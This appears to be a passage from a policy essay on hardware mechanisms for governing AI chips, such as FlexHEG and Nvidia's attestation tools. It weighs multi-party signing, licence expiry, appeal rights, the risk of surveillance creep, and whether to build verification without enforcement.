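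Dividing a power among several keys protects against a single thief, corrupt official or hostile government, but the right number of signatures depends on what is being authorised. New rules should require many signatures. For a licence that keeps a chip running, Aarne and Petrie suggest that any one of several major states could sign, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. Current products divide control much less. One of Nvidia's network processors can store a customer's own certificates, but this doesn't give the customer a vote on Nvidia's updates.

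Public source code helps outsiders find hidden functions, but only if they can confirm that the device runs that code. FlexHEG's designers want the whole design to be open. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is only partly open, because customers can't inspect its cloud service.

Logs of the verifier's own actions can reveal misuse that leaves no other trace. For example, a regulator's system could record who looked up a cloud customer, when and on what authority. Someone outside the regulator should hold a copy, since the intruders in the Greek wiretapping case hid their list of targets inside the system they had broken into. METR logs its own security slips, but a cloud customer wouldn't learn from that kind of log that an official had searched the customer's records.

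Penalties deter people whom the authorities can identify and punish, but they are unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service. Non-disclosure agreements deter outside evaluators from leaking secrets. California's AI safety law penalises developers that break the rules, but not officials who misuse what developers tell them.

Expiry dates keep a temporary power from becoming permanent through neglect. The projects that Apollo Research and Transluce agreed with OpenAI have end dates, so both need a new agreement to continue. With FlexHEG, by contrast, the chip locks when its rules expire, which gives the owner an urgent reason to accept whatever rules come next. When a legal power expires, the restriction should end and the chip should keep working.

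A right of appeal can correct mistakes and expose unfair treatment, but it may come too late. The supply chain law normally requires an agency to notify a company and let it respond before excluding it, but the agency can delay this in an urgent case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the department notified Anthropic of its exclusion on 4 March, with immediate effect. In April, the court declined to suspend the exclusion, and it ruled on 25 September, 205 days after the notice.

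If a government refused to renew a company's 90-day chip licences, an appeal could end almost four months after the last chip had stopped. Licences would therefore have to stay valid during an appeal, except perhaps in an emergency. Nvidia's attestation service can report why some certificates were cancelled, which would help an owner contest the decision, but the owner would still need someone independent to hear the complaint.

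### The case against building

Opponents argue that once a tool exists, people will find new uses for it. A legislature that would never pay for a new surveillance system might approve a small change to an existing one. This objection applies especially to FlexHEG because its designers want it to be easy to update. Updates would let it respond to unforeseen dangers, but they would also let people use it for purposes its designers didn't foresee. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse".

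The risk of expansion is a reason not to build the tools only if expansion is likely and legal limits are too weak to stop it. There is some evidence for both. American technicians reportedly used the UN's monitoring equipment in Iraq to spy, a court made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted, and Nvidia turned an optional tool into a requirement within a year. But expansion is not inevitable. Congress narrowed the Chip Security Act while debating it, Apple gave up its plan to scan photos, and the predicted lockout of rival PC software mostly didn't happen.

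The argument that the tools concentrate power depends less on evidence about how people will behave. A body that can stop every advanced chip has that power even if it never uses it, and other states will plan accordingly. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown controlled by a single government, but a much weaker one against a device that only produces evidence.

### The case for building

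Nora Ammann and Dalrymple argue for building the tools in an essay for IFP, an American think tank. They say that without private ways to verify AI, governments must either go without oversight and risk misuse, or monitor people intrusively. They propose a public research programme that would produce a working prototype over three years for about $30 million, and they want the work done openly so that outsiders can look for backdoors.

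They also expect developers and customers to benefit. They compare the AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had been driven and were reluctant to buy. But they think companies won't develop the hardware themselves, or won't do so soon enough, because no single company has the right mix of skills and incentives.

Their argument assumes that governments worried enough about AI will act whether or not a private tool exists. Aarne and Petrie make the same point, noting that the United States already controls and monitors chip exports. The other possible outcome is no oversight at all, as with the Biological Weapons Convention, for which the United States rejected inspections partly to protect trade secrets.

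The argument also requires governments to use the private tool instead of the intrusive one, and there is less evidence that they will. Chemical weapons inspectors accept covered equipment and limited tests. But the judge in the ChatGPT case refused to let OpenAI hand over only the relevant chats, and Nvidia's location tool collects far more than location. Officials who can get the raw data may not accept a tool that gives only a yes-or-no answer.

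Legislators could make substitution more likely by banning demands for raw data wherever a private check would do. The supply chain law similarly requires an agency to find that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". But the department made that finding about Anthropic and the court upheld the exclusion, so such a requirement may not restrain agencies much if judges defer to them on national security.

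Ammann and Dalrymple rejected zero-knowledge proofs because they needed far too much computation to use on AI. FlashProve has since weakened the case for building new hardware to check a model's replies, but not for building it to check how a company trained the model.

### Building only the part that observes

Some people might accept chips that verify but reject chips that enforce. Petrie and colleagues argue that verification alone would give states no coercive power they don't already have. That is strictly true, but cheaper checks could lead to more checks. A regulator that can afford one audit a year might ask for daily signed reports if each cost almost nothing. Aarne and Petrie concede that the technology could make some reporting requirements easier to impose.

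It may also be hard to keep verification separate from enforcement. If the guarantee processor can block the AI chip and accepts updates, a later update could add enforcement to a chip that only verifies. Designers could prevent this by giving the processor no physical means of stopping the chip. A government that wanted enforcement would then have to replace the hardware, which would take years and be hard to do secretly. But with this design, the chips couldn't stop a dangerous training run in an emergency, even if every approver wanted them to.
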